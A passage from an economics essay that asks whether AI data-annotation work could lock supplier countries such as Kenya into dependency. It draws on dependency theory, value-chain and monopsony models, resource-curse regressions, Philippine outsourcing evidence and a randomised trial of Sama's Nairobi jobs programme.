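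The sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later Brazil's president, and the Chilean historian Enzo Faletto argued in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* that a dependent economy could grow, and that both domestic politics and foreign companies would shape how it grew. Landowners, industrialists, workers and officials formed different alliances in each country, and some used the state to build industries. These economies still relied on foreigners for technology and finance, and their growth might benefit only part of the population.

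Peter Evans studied this process in Brazil in *Dependent Development* (1979). He described a "triple alliance" of multinational companies, state-owned firms and large local businesses. Each needed the others because the multinationals had technology, the state controlled market access and could finance heavy industry, and local owners had political connections. Factories multiplied, but the multinationals kept most of their research at home, and much of the population gained little.

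A data-work industry could develop in the same way. Foreign developers would bring contracts, local outsourcing companies would manage the staff, and the government would provide tax breaks and internet cables. Employment and exports would rise, and every member of the alliance would benefit. But if the developers kept model-building at home, the country could spend decades improving only at annotation. Rising exports alone would therefore not refute this version of dependency theory.

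### South Korea and the problem of testing the theory

South Korea is a more serious problem for dependency theory. If subordinate ties to richer economies hold countries back, South Korea should have stayed in the periphery. It had been a Japanese colony and was poor in 1960, but it now has some of the world's leading electronics companies.

Kvangraven (2020), in *Beyond the Stereotype*, replies that Korea escaped dependency because its circumstances removed several of the usual constraints. Japan built industry in Korea as part of its plans to conquer China and brought Korean businessmen into that effort. After independence, the Korean government protected its markets and bought licences for foreign technology so that Korean companies could own the factories. Korea imported far more than it exported for many years. Most countries would have run out of foreign currency, but Cold War politics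 gave Korea unusually generous access to it.

Her comparison is with Indonesia, where manufacturing grew from about 9% of GDP in 1960 to 24% in 2012. The country had some successes, including moving from exporting logs to exporting plywood. But much of the growth in manufactured exports between 1980 and 1992 came from Japanese companies that used Indonesia as an export base. Their factories relied on Japanese technology, and Indonesia remained a net importer of advanced technology.

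A supplier country that wanted to follow Korea's example in AI would have to import computing equipment, licences and expertise for years before it sold much AI of its own. Kvangraven's account suggests that the hard part would be finding someone to pay for these imports, since annotation earnings of the size likely in Kenya could not cover them.

Kvangraven defends dependency theory as a research programme, a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos for a group of theories that share a central hypothesis but may disagree about the rest. The central hypothesis here is that capitalist development tends to widen the differences between countries. Dependency theorists also take a global historical approach and study what each country produces, how it produces it, and the constraints that peripheral economies face. Kvangraven accepts that some countries catch up but thinks catching up is unlikely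 and difficult. She also argues that a regression comparing countries at one moment can't test a claim about how economic relationships develop over time.

That defence answers critics who think dependency theory ruled out any industrialisation in the periphery. It is less convincing as a reply to the charge that no evidence could count against the theory, since dependency can be used to explain why a country stays poor, and historians can usually find some special circumstance that helped a country become rich. In 1975 the economist Sanjaya Lall argued that "dependence" was a useful concept only if it named features that poorer economies had and richer ones lacked, and if those features could be shown to harm development. Kvangraven agrees that some dependency theorists failed this test, but she thinks most offered causal explanations.

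For data work, Lall's standard would require evidence of a specific obstacle, such as contracts that forbid an outsourcing company to build competing products, or the best local programmers spending their careers managing annotation teams. Low pay and foreign clients alone would not show lock-in, since many countries that later became rich once had both.

### Control over the chain, over knowledge and over data

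Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon tried to describe such obstacles more exactly in *The governance of global value chains* (2005), which sets out a widely used framework. In their account, a lead firm's control over its suppliers depends on how complex its requirements are, how easily it can write them down and how capable the suppliers are. If the requirements are simple and many suppliers can meet them, the firm can switch suppliers whenever it likes. If the requirements are complex but easy to write down, and the suppliers aren't very capable, the firm supervises them closely and they depend on it. If a capable supplier does work that the firm can't fully specify, the two have to solve problems together, and the supplier learns more.

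Developers write detailed instructions for annotators, which makes it easy to replace one vendor with another. Specialist work leaves more room for a close relationship with suppliers. For example, a developer may not be able to write down what makes a legal argument persuasive, and may need to discuss doubtful cases with the lawyers who rate its model's answers.

The main weakness of this approach is that a lead firm's power is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. An annotation company may earn thin profits because a client dominates it or because many rivals offer the same service, and limits on the client's conduct would help only in the first case. Kvangraven objects instead that mainstream research on value chains treats upgrading as a matter of each firm's competitiveness and assumes that other countries can repeat East Asia's success. She thinks it neglects the political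 and financial constraints that poorer countries face.

In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), the economist Cecilia Rikap describes "intellectual monopolies", companies that organise research by many other people and keep most of the profit. A large technology company may work with universities, fund start-ups and run cloud services that other firms depend on. Each partner knows its own part of the work, while the company can combine all the parts and protect the result with patents or secrecy. It then uses the profits and data from one generation of products to develop the next. A data-work company is in a weaker position than these universities, because its staff may not even know which model their labels are for.

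Open models are a problem for a theory of monopolised knowledge, since a firm in a supplier country can download one and adapt it. Foster argues that leading companies release models as part of their competition for technological leadership, and that other firms may still learn from them. He also cites critics who call much of this "open washing", because companies often release a model without the information needed to understand or reproduce it. A Kenyan company may therefore use an open model to build a product without learning how to build the next model. It also depends on the developer to release another one.

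In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue more broadly that companies now take data from people's lives much as colonial powers took land and natural resources. Technology companies describe data as a by-product that is free for anyone who can collect it, like colonisers who described land as empty so that they could claim it. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud to people who couldn't understand it before taking their land. They call this "data colonialism" and think it is preparing the way for a new stage of capitalism.

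Comparing data collection to colonialism draws attention to how little choice people have about handing over data. But conquest and forced labour were central to colonial rule, and a person who clicks "accept" in exchange for free maps has not experienced anything similar. The theory also applies everywhere, since a company collects data from a teenager in Paris in much the same way as from one in Nairobi. Data colonialism therefore can't by itself explain why supplier countries would do worse than France. Differences in privacy law and in the ownership of technology companies would have to explain much of the gap. The theory also doesn't predict how much data would cost if people could refuse to give it away.

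### A buyer with power over wages

Monopsony is a buyer's power to hold prices down, the counterpart of a monopolist's power to raise them. In the labour market, it arises when workers can't easily change employers.

Suppose an annotation company employs 100 people at $2.00 an hour and would have to offer $2.02 to attract one more. If it pays everyone the same rate, the extra worker costs $2.02 plus a two-cent rise for each of the other 100:

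$2.02 + (100 × $0.02) = $4.02 an hour

The company will keep hiring only while another hour of work is worth at least $4.02 to it, about twice what its existing staff earn per hour.

The size of the gap depends on how strongly workers respond to pay. In the standard model, the wage is

w = V × ε / (1 + ε)

where V is the value of an extra hour of work to the employer, and ε is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. In the example ε is 1, so the wage is half of V. If ε were 4, workers would receive 80% of V. Arindrajit Dube and colleagues estimated in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020) that ε was only around 0.1 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which would imply pay of about 9% of V. That is probably too low to take literally, because the formula assumes that every client calculates the most profitable rate, and many of them may just pick a round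 number. But it does suggest that a website full of competing clients can still leave workers with little bargaining power.

Monopsony and Lewis's surplus labour both lead to low pay, but a minimum wage would have different effects under each. In Lewis's model the employer can hire any number of people at the going rate, so ε is extremely large and the formula gives almost no gap between pay and V. Pay is low because the workers' alternatives are poor, and a minimum wage would probably reduce employment. Under monopsony, a moderate minimum wage could raise both pay and employment, because the company would no longer have to give everyone a rise to hire one more person. Even then, a client might move the work abroad if it could.

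### Why a dataset may be cheap

Pricing data is a different problem because a copy costs almost nothing to make. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that society gains when data spread widely, since many firms can use the same data at once. But a firm that owns data may refuse to share them for fear that a rival will use them to replace it. In the model, people who own their data weigh the loss of privacy against the income from selling to several firms, and the result can be close to the best for society.

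By the same reasoning, a supplier country could sell its data exclusively to one developer or share it among several. Suppose a set of medical scans is worth $8 million to a developer with exclusive access. If sharing the scans among five developers reduced their value to $1 million for each, the country would earn more from an exclusive sale. If the five served different markets and each still valued the scans at $3 million, the country could ask for up to $15 million in total. Either way, it would need to stop the first buyer from passing the scans on.

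Residents' data can also be cheap because one person's data reveal information about similar people. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Too Much Data* with two users and one platform. Full information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at 0.5, so she is willing to sell. If the two users are almost identical, her data tell the platform nearly everything about the second user, who then has almost no privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for almost nothing. Once the second user sells, the first user's data add almost no new information, so her price falls as well and the platform gets both users' data for close to zero.

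The effect is weaker when users are less alike. If ρ is the correlation between them, and each user's data measure her exactly, the other user's data already reveal a share ρ² of the information about her. When both sell, the lowest price a user will accept is

p = v(1 − ρ²)

where v is the value she places on her privacy. With v at 0.5, the price is 0.5 if the users have nothing in common. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.095, a fall of 81%.

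Low prices are sometimes efficient in this model. If both users value their privacy at less than the platform values the information, it is best for them to share, and the low price only determines who benefits. But if the second user is a dissident with a lot to lose, the first user's sale harms her and nobody compensates her. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary alter the data before the sale to remove what it reveals about other people.

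Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan reach a related result in *The Economics of Social Data*, which models a company that buys data from consumers and resells the information to businesses. As the number of consumers grows, each person's data add less to what the company can learn from everyone else's, and the company can eventually capture the whole value of the information.

These models explain why one person can't usually earn much by selling her browsing history, but they are less informative about a ministry that holds a whole population's records. In the two-user example, users can only accept or refuse the platform's offers, so the buyer has all the bargaining power by assumption. A ministry could make a counter-offer. It would also be selling useful information, not only seeking compensation for lost privacy, and its price would depend on how much its records added to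 the data the developer already had.

### Two countries with data to sell

Suppose countries A and B each have a dataset that one developer wants. Either dataset is worth 10 to the developer on its own, and the two together are worth 11. They might be street photographs from neighbouring cities, where the second set is mostly more of the same. A developer that already has A's photographs gains only 1 by adding B's:

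11 − 10 = 1

If the countries sell separately, neither can charge more than 1. When both charge 1, the developer buys both datasets for 2 and keeps a gain of 9. If A raises its price to 1.5, the developer does better by buying only from B. If the countries sell through a single agent that offers both datasets or nothing, the agent could ask for up to 11.

Now suppose each dataset is worth 2 alone, but the two are still worth 11 together, so the second dataset now adds 9. For example, one country might have medical scans, and the other might have the diagnoses doctors made from similar scans.

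| | Similar datasets | Complementary datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Value of either one alone | 10 | 2 |
| Value of both | 11 | 11 |
| Added by the second | 1 | 9 |
| What separate sellers could get | 1 each | Between 2 and 9 each, and no more than 11 in total |
| What joint sellers could seek | Up to 11 | Up to 11 |

Joint selling helps in different ways in the two cases. With similar datasets, it stops the countries from undercutting each other, but the agreement is fragile. If A and B plan to share 11 equally, each expects 5.5, and A could offer the developer a separate deal at 6. The developer would gain 4 by accepting, and B would be left with a dataset worth only 1 more. With complementary datasets, separate sellers already have plenty of bargaining power, and joint selling keeps them from asking for too much between them. If each insists on 9, the developer would have to pay 18 for something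 worth 11, so neither sells anything. Joint bargaining also faces other obstacles, including the difficulty of checking what each member has sold.

Most simple annotation resembles the street photographs. A label made in Kenya is as useful as the same label made in the Philippines, so one more country willing to produce it adds very little. Speech data from a little-recorded language could be closer to the complementary case. A developer may already have a model that handles a hundred languages and need only a modest amount of speech to add another. Those recordings might be worth far more combined with the model than on their own.

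Scarcity gives the seller leverage only if the developer wants the language and has no cheaper way to get it. A language with 50,000 speakers, most of them poor, may be almost absent from the internet and still add nothing to a company's profits. A developer might also need fewer recordings of a language if it can use those of a closely related one, such as Zulu recordings for Xhosa.

The cost of making new recordings also limits what a supplier can charge for existing ones. Suppose adding a language would bring a developer $3 million in profit, and a national archive has 1,000 hours of transcribed speech. If the developer could hire speakers to record and transcribe the same amount for $100 per hour of speech, it could replace the archive for $100,000. It would pay the archive somewhat more than that to avoid the delay, but nowhere near $3 million. The replacement cost depends on what speakers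 of the language can earn elsewhere, so the abundant labour Lewis described can hold down the price of data as well as wages.

Records of the past are harder to replace, because a developer can't hire people to produce twenty years of cancer histories or the voices of speakers who have died. A country that holds such records, and has not already published them or licensed them to everyone, could bargain for a substantial share of the value they add. As with Lewis's cocoa land, the benefit would go to whoever controlled access, which might be a hospital, a ministry or a foreign research partner. The clerks who digitised the files would probably earn the same wage as before.

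## Country statistics on commodity and labour exporters

No country has exported annotation long enough, or in large enough amounts, for economists to measure its effect on growth. But they have decades of figures on countries that export oil, copper and coffee, and some figures on countries that export workers and office services. These figures can show whether earlier suppliers suffered the harms the two theories predict, and roughly how large the harms were.

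### The original growth regression

Much of the modern debate goes back to a paper that the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner circulated in 1995. An updated version, *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1997), covered 95 developing countries. It compared each country's exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of GDP, with the country's growth over the next 20 years. It adjusted for income in 1970 because poorer countries sometimes grow faster by catching up.

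Primary exports averaged 16% of GDP, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In the simplest regression, a country one standard deviation more dependent on these exports grew 1.51 percentage points more slowly each year. After 20 years, that would leave it with about a quarter less output per person of working age. The lowest estimate was 0.62 points a year, which would leave it with about 12% less.

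The pattern remained when Sachs and Warner adjusted for openness to trade, the rule of law, investment and changes in export prices, and it hardly changed when they left out the oil exporters. It appeared both in the 1970s, when commodity prices were booming, and in the 1980s, when they fell. Manufactured exports grew more slowly in resource-dependent countries, as the Dutch disease models predict. Sachs and Warner later added in *The curse of natural resources* that resource-rich countries tended to have high prices and may have missed out on export-led growth as a result.

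Their first estimate gives a rough upper limit on how much annotation could slow growth. Each extra percentage point of GDP in primary exports is associated with annual growth about 0.09 percentage points slower. The 100,000 Kenyan annotators imagined earlier would produce exports worth about 0.5% of GDP, so even if labels were as harmful as the average commodity, growth would slow by about 0.05 points a year. After 20 years, Kenya would be about 1% poorer than it would otherwise have been.

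### When institutions are good enough

Sachs and Warner thought institutions explained little of the curse. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik disagreed, and tested their model of producers and grabbers on much the same data, covering 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They rated each country's institutions from 0 to 1, using scores for corruption, the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, and the risk that a government would seize property or break contracts. They then let the effect of resources vary with the rating:

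change in annual growth = (−14.34 + 15.40 × Q) × change in resource share

The resource share is primary exports divided by national income. When it rises from 10% to 20%, annual growth falls by about 0.66 percentage points in a country with an institutional rating of 0.5. Growth doesn't change in a country rated 0.93, and it increases in countries rated higher. Only 15 of the 87 countries reached 0.93, so most developing countries lacked institutions good enough to avoid the slower growth.

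The ratings date from the 1980s, well after the growth period began, so a country might have received a low rating partly because its economy had already done badly. Foreign analysts produced the ratings, and they may have thought better of a government whose economy was growing.

### Poor countries look dependent

Reverse causation is a more general problem with these regressions. Suppose two countries each export $2 billion of copper a year, and in 1950 the rest of each economy is worth $8 billion, so copper is 20% of GDP in both. One builds ports, schools and factories, and by 1970 the rest of its economy is worth $38 billion and copper has fallen to 5% of GDP. The other has not changed. If the first country keeps growing after 1970 and the second does not, a regression that starts in 1970 will show that the more copper-dependent country grew more slowly. But both countries exported the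 same amount of copper throughout, and the second is more dependent on it because the rest of its economy did not grow.

Sachs and Warner anticipated this objection and added growth in the 1960s to their regression, which made no difference to the result. This partly answers the objection, but one decade of growth can't capture everything that made some countries poor before 1960.

In 2008, Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte separated resource dependence from resource abundance. Dependence is the share of resources in exports or GDP, so it changes whenever the rest of the economy does. Abundance is the value of the resources, which they took from World Bank estimates of each country's natural wealth. In a sample of about 60 countries between 1970 and 2000, dependence had no effect on growth once they accounted for the causes of dependence, while abundance was associated with faster growth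 and better institutions.

Their measure of abundance has a similar weakness. Nobody knows how much copper a country has until someone looks for it, and mining companies prefer to look where they trust the courts. Frederick van der Ploeg and Steven Poelhekke also noted that the World Bank calculated natural wealth from the income countries were already earning from extraction. A well-run country may therefore appear richer in minerals than a badly run one with the same deposits.

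Following the same country over time avoids some of these difficulties, because its geography and colonial history stay the same. *The Dutch Disease Revisited* (Reisinezhad, 2020) reviews a study by Osmel Manzano and Roberto Rigobon in which the curse disappeared once they accounted for such fixed differences between countries. Brock Smith compared countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950 with countries that did not. He combined some of the countries without discoveries into a composite that had followed a similar path before the discovery. He found that discoveries raised income in the long run.

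Reisinezhad's own results are less favourable to resource exporters. Using a statistical method designed to reduce reverse causation, he found in data on 132 countries from 1970 to 2014 that resource booms raised the real exchange rate, which slowed growth in manufacturing more than in services. Dutch disease may therefore be real even if the overall curse is not, since a country can lose factories and still gain more from the resource than it loses.

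Matata Ponyo Mapon, a former prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the economist Jean-Paul Tsasa examined mineral exporters in *L'artefact de la malédiction des ressources naturelles* (2019). They found that all the mineral-rich countries that performed poorly had a narrow range of exports, but so did some countries that performed well. They blame leadership and governance for the poor performance. A narrow range of exports could equally be a result of poor performance.

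The same mistake would be easy to make with data work. If Madagascar's other industries shrank while its annotation earnings stayed the same, annotation would make up a larger share of exports, and the country would appear more dependent on it. Annotation earnings per resident would be a better measure, because they would not rise just because a clothing factory closed.

### What the studies add up to

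*Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) combined 605 estimates of the effect of natural resources on growth from 43 studies. About 40% were negative, 40% showed no effect and 20% were positive. The paper concluded that overall support for the resource curse was weak.

The percentages are shares of individual regressions, not papers, so they don't measure how many researchers reached each conclusion. This is clear from an earlier version by Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015), which used 402 estimates from 33 studies. An estimate counts as "negative" only if it is also statistically significant at the 5% level. Brunnschweiler and Bulte's paper supplied 52 of the 402, or about one in eight, while another paper supplied only one. Many of the studies also use the same countries and decades, so the estimates are far from independent.

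The studies measured resources in different ways, so Havranek and his co-authors converted each result to a common scale, the partial correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. An estimate with t = −2 and 60 degrees of freedom becomes −2/√64, or −0.25. The conversion makes the results comparable. It measures how closely resources and growth move together, but not how many percentage points of growth a country loses.

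If resources had no effect anywhere and the studies were sound, about 2.5% of results would be significantly negative by chance, and another 2.5% significantly positive. The actual figures are 40% and 20%, which suggests that the effect varies with the country, the resource or the method. Studies that let the effect depend on institutions reached different results from those that didn't, and better institutions made a curse less likely. Adjusting for investment also changed the results, perhaps because resource income displaces other investment. Oil did less harm than diamonds and precious metals, which are easier to steal and fight over.

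Havranek and Horvath write in a column on the work that most researchers do not seem to have reported their results in a systematically biased way. This suggests that selective publication does not explain the negative findings, even though journals may prefer a surprising curse to a null result.

This evidence makes it unlikely that supplier countries will automatically suffer serious harm, but it doesn't rule out harm in a country with weak institutions. The meta-analysis covered only resources that come from a narrow geographic or economic base, and data work doesn't come from such a base.

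### Oil and democracy

Researchers had a similar dispute over the evidence on institutions. Ross's 2001 study, which supported the rentier effect, used annual data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. It found that states that relied more on oil and mineral exports were less democratic five years later. But this kind of study compares countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark, which differed in many ways before anyone found oil.

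In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and whether they fell behind neighbours that had few resources. They found neither effect over the long run, and if anything, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

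In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that Haber and Menaldo had mixed two different periods. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies controlled much of the world's oil and kept a large part of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after this change.

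If they are right, the effect depends on whether the government receives the rent, and data work today looks more like oil before nationalisation. Large fees for public records would move a country closer to the conditions under which oil seems to have protected autocrats.

### Four centuries of commodity prices

Prebisch's evidence for falling commodity prices came from a single set of British trade figures. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis: Four Centuries of Evidence* (2010), by David Harvey, Neil Kellard, Jakob Madsen and Mark Wohar, uses much longer records. It covers the prices of 25 primary commodities relative to manufactures, with some series starting in 1650 and all ending in 2005.

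Long price records are difficult to test for trends because shocks can last for decades. If a war doubles the price of sugar and the price takes 30 years to come down, an ordinary regression may mistake the fall for a permanent trend. Harvey and his co-authors used tests that work whether shocks fade or persist. They found a significant decline in the prices of 11 of the 25 commodities, over all or part of the record. None of the other 14 showed a significant rise.

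This supports a weaker claim than Prebisch's. Exporters of primary products had reason to expect their prices to fall or stay flat relative to those of manufactures, but falling prices were not a general law. John Cuddington and colleagues concluded that a sudden drop around 1921 fits average commodity prices in the twentieth century better than a steady decline. A sudden drop would be closer to what annotators might face if a new model learned to do their task.

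Even after adjusting for changes in terms of trade, Sachs and Warner also found that resource exporters grew more slowly, so any curse in those decades must have had causes besides falling prices.

Nobody has published a comparable price series for annotation, and one would be hard to build because the product has changed. A tonne of copper was much the same in 2005 as in 1905, but a "label" might have been a box around a car in 2016 and might be a doctor's page of comments on a chatbot's diagnosis in 2026. Average pay per label could rise even if the price of every kind of label fell.

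### Remittances in the Philippines

Office services and migrant labour are closer to data work than copper is, and the Philippines exports both on a large scale. Vu (2022), in *Remittances, the Dutch Disease, and Premature Deindustrialization in the Philippines*, studied the money that Filipinos abroad send home, which rose from 1.1% of GDP in 1980 to 9.9% in 1998 and has since stayed between 7% and 10%. Over the same period, industry's share of GDP fell from nearly 40% to below 30% while the country was still fairly poor. Richer countries mostly began to lose industry at much higher incomes.

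Two trends can coincide without one causing the other, so Vu used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of itself and the others. The Philippine variables are remittances, industry's share of GDP, consumer prices and the real exchange rate. The model also includes world industrial production, because a global boom would raise both migrants' wages and demand for Philippine goods. Vu then traced what happened after remittances rose unexpectedly.

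A 10% rise in remittances raised the real exchange rate from the first year. Industry's share of GDP rose at first, probably because families spent some of the money on local goods, but then fell. After five or six years it was about 0.1 percentage points lower than it would have been without the increase in remittances. Consumer prices fell at first and rose later.

This is a mild case of Dutch disease. With remittances near 10% of GDP, a 10% rise is worth about 1% of GDP and lowers industry's share by only a tenth of a point. That share has fallen by about ten points since the early 1980s. If annotation pay had the same effect per dollar, the 0.27% of GDP in the Kenyan example would lower industry's share by about 0.03 points. Repeated increases could have a cumulative effect, but multiplying Vu's figure by 40 years of growth would be wrong because the increase in his model is a surprise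 that gradually fades.

His result depends on the assumption that remittances can affect prices and industry within the same year, but prices and industry can affect remittances only later. Vu justifies this by noting that official statistics come out with a delay. But a nurse in Dubai may send more money home the same month she hears from her family that her brother's factory has closed. The model would then count some effects of industrial decline as effects of remittances. The sample also covers only 43 years of annual data, and the error bands in Vu's charts cover the middle 68% of simulated results instead of the usual 95%.

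Reisinezhad describes a study by Lartey and colleagues that covered 109 countries from 1990 to 2003 and found that higher remittances went with a larger service sector and a smaller manufacturing sector.

### Outsourcing is a different kind of income

Remittances and outsourcing reach the Philippine economy in different ways, though commentary often treats them as one flow of dollars, partly because they are now about the same size. In 2024, the central bank counted $38.3 billion in personal remittances, and IBPAP, the outsourcing industry's association, reported revenue of $38 billion and 1.82 million employees. Remittances and outsourcing revenue were each a little over 8% of GDP.

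| | Remittances | Outsourcing income |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work takes place | Abroad | In the Philippines |
| Who receives the money first | Migrants' families | Companies, which pay staff, suppliers and owners |
| Effect on other local employers | Some potential staff have emigrated | They compete with call centres for staff |
| Where workers gain experience | Mostly in foreign workplaces | In local offices |
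| Exposure to office automation | Low for nurses, sailors and domestic workers | High for routine calls and data entry |

Remittances and outsourcing income can both raise local prices when people spend them, so Vu's findings are relevant to the spending effect of outsourcing. They don't cover competition for staff or the possible benefits of having the companies in the country. His model also omits outsourcing income. The outsourcing industry grew rapidly in the second half of his sample, and if it pushed up the exchange rate while remittances were rising, the model's estimate of the effect of remittances may include some of the effect of outsourcing.

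The best recent evidence on outsourcing itself comes from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines* (Tsang, 2025), written for AMRO's 2025 review, uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. These tables can be used to trace a foreign client's payment through the economy. Suppose a client pays $100 to a call centre, which spends $70 on wages and profit, $20 on local rent and electricity, and $10 on imported equipment. The landlord and the power company then pay their staff and import some of their supplies. Eventually, every dollar becomes either income earned in the country or a payment for imports.

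Outsourcing and finance turned more of each dollar into domestic income, and spent less of it on imports, than manufacturing or tourism did. The import content of manufacturing has risen since 2011. Tsang calls the country's manufacturing base shallow because factories depend heavily on imported parts and buy little from local suppliers. He thinks this makes it harder to create stable jobs for poorer workers and worsens inequality.

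High domestic content is usually good for a country, and it distinguishes outsourcing from oil production that relies on foreign machinery. But it also leaves people in the country with more of each export dollar to spend on local services, which strengthens the spending effect in Dutch disease. Domestic content includes all income earned in the country, even if it belongs to foreigners. The profits of an American-owned call centre in Manila count as Philippine value added even if the company sends them to Texas.

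Tsang attributes the weakness of Philippine manufacturing to expensive electricity and transport, the cost of complying with regulations, and poor infrastructure, rather than to outsourcing. Factories might have struggled with these problems even without call centres. Services now make up about 60% of GDP and contributed two thirds of growth over the past decade, so outsourcing may have left the country better off even if it did hold back manufacturing.

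Tsang worries more that the outsourcing income might not last. The Philippines specialises in telephone support and in office tasks that follow fixed rules, and he warns that AI tools could quickly erode its advantage in both. An economy that had lost factories to outsourcing would not necessarily regain them if it then lost the outsourcing. He recommends moving into more analytical work and into offices where multinationals run their own technology and finance operations.

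### Joining value chains and moving up them

The important question for dependency theory is whether countries that enter a value chain at the bottom stay there. Trade economists measure two kinds of participation in value chains. Backward participation is the foreign content of a country's exports, such as Korean chips in a phone that Vietnam exports. Forward participation is a country's own content in other countries' exports, such as Chilean copper in a car that Germany exports. Annotation is mainly forward participation, since the labels become part of a model that a developer sells around the world.

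Latin America and Africa's combined share of world goods exports, excluding fuels, rose from under 9% in 2000 to 12.3% in 2024, according to *Resilience and Reglobalization* (Estevadeordal, Cano Moncada and colleagues), a chapter of the *Global Value Chain Development Report 2025* from the World Trade Organization and partner institutions. Participation in value chains also rose in most Latin American economies, by 6 to 10 percentage points between 1995 and 2011, but gains since then have been small and uneven. The pattern in Africa is similar.

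Estevadeordal and colleagues conclude that local firms in these regions mostly do simple, low-margin work, while foreign-controlled firms dominate the more valuable stages. Expensive internet access is a particular obstacle to data work. Fixed broadband in Africa costs about 21% of average monthly income, compared with 5% in other regions, and mobile connections are not adequate for firms that provide services online.

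The report's *Key Messages and Findings* describes many economies in both regions as "locked into" such tasks. The figures show that these economies have long held low-value roles, but that is not enough to establish lock-in. Expensive broadband would hold a country back whether or not it had ever joined a value chain. Also, the chapter's main example of foreign firms taking the valuable stages is China's electronics industry, and China did move up.

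*Technology, Productivity and Inclusive Growth Through Global Value Chains* (Foster-McGregor and Zhu, 2025) reviews a study of 2007 to 2018 in which economies that participated more in global value chains had faster growth in output per worker. Forward participation seemed to help even at low levels, while backward participation had little effect until it was fairly high. Another study it reviews found the largest gains in countries that were furthest behind, especially in industries that use sophisticated parts. But higher productivity did not usually bring more jobs, because meeting foreign buyers' standards often required automation.

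The favourable finding on forward participation may not apply to annotation, because the measure includes very different exports. A country can get the same score by exporting crude oil, aircraft parts or labelled photographs, but its suppliers will learn different things from each. Angola and Nigeria increased their forward participation mainly by selling more commodities.

Records of individual firms are more informative about learning. Foster-McGregor and Zhu summarise a study by Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez that tracked nearly every firm in Costa Rica from 2008 to 2017. After a local firm made its first sale to a multinational, it typically hired more people and became more productive within four years. Its sales to other customers dipped at first but later grew by about 20%. In a survey, 44% of suppliers said multinationals had given them direct help, such as blueprints, inspections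 and operational advice, and 78% said the first contract made it easier to win others.

A data-work company could gain in the same way if its clients visited, explained their standards and recommended it to others. But the Costa Rican firms may already have been improving before the multinationals chose them. Following each firm before and after its first sale makes this easier to detect.

One of the chapter's figures shows that lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income economies have roughly doubled their average income relative to rich countries since 1990, while low-income economies have not caught up at all. However, the chapter groups countries by their income in 2023. Poor countries that grew fast after 1990 have moved into higher groups, so the low-income group consists largely of countries that did not grow. The comparison would therefore show little catching up among the poorest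 countries even if joining value chains had helped many poor countries raise their incomes.

### The missing annotation figures

None of these datasets has a separate line for annotation. Trade statistics usually record it under computer services or other business services, together with software, accounting and consulting. Tsang's tables are even coarser and list outsourcing under "other business activities". When a French developer pays an American platform that pays a worker in Antananarivo, the trade may appear as an American export to France and an American import from Madagascar. A bank might record a $200 payment to the worker as a family remittance. Fees for government data are even harder to find.

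Better records would not be enough, because the likely effects are small and countries differ for so many other reasons. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of countries needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them:

n ≈ 16σ² / d²

Here σ is how much growth varies between otherwise similar countries, and d is the difference in growth between the two groups. Suppose σ is 1.5 percentage points. To detect the 0.05-point slowdown in the Kenyan example, researchers would need about 14,400 countries with annotation industries and as many without. If annotation grew to 8% of GDP, as outsourcing has in the Philippines, and slowed growth as much per dollar as commodity exports did in Sachs and Warner's study, the slowdown would be about 0.75 points, and researchers would need 64 countries in each group.

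Very few countries earn that much from outsourcing. Those that do have many English speakers or close ties to a rich neighbour, which a typical supplier country lacks. Annotation for modern AI is little more than a decade old, while Sachs and Warner needed 20 years of growth data for each country. By the time 20 years of data exist for annotation, the work may have changed too much for the early years to be a useful guide.

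## Experiments on outsourced digital jobs

A study of a few hundred people is enough to measure what an annotation job does for a worker, whereas detecting annotation's likely effect on economic growth would take thousands of countries. The main requirement is that researchers choose at random which of a group of similar job-seekers get the opportunity. If those chosen later earn much more or less than the rest, the difference is probably due to the opportunity and not to talent or family connections.

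### The Sama trial

Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, ran such a trial with Sama, a company whose Nairobi office labels images and prepares other data for clients such as Google and Walmart. Sama offered a free ten-day course in basic computing, data work and job-hunting. Applicants had to be aged 18 to 35, have a secondary-school certificate and know English. Half were women, and about 60% had no job.

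The researchers randomly divided 1,115 applicants into three groups. The 281 people in the control group did not get a place on the course. Another 286 got a place but could not apply for jobs at Sama. The remaining 548 got a place and a referral to Sama, but still had to pass its interviews. About half of them worked there at some point. The jobs paid an average of $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

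Interviewers telephoned the participants about 16 months after the start and again after about 2.5 years. By the second survey, the referral group was earning 37% more than the controls. The difference was 60% among women and 26% among men.

| At the final survey | Control average | Effect of training only | Effect of training and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (shillings) | 13,440 | +2,033, not significant | +4,973 |
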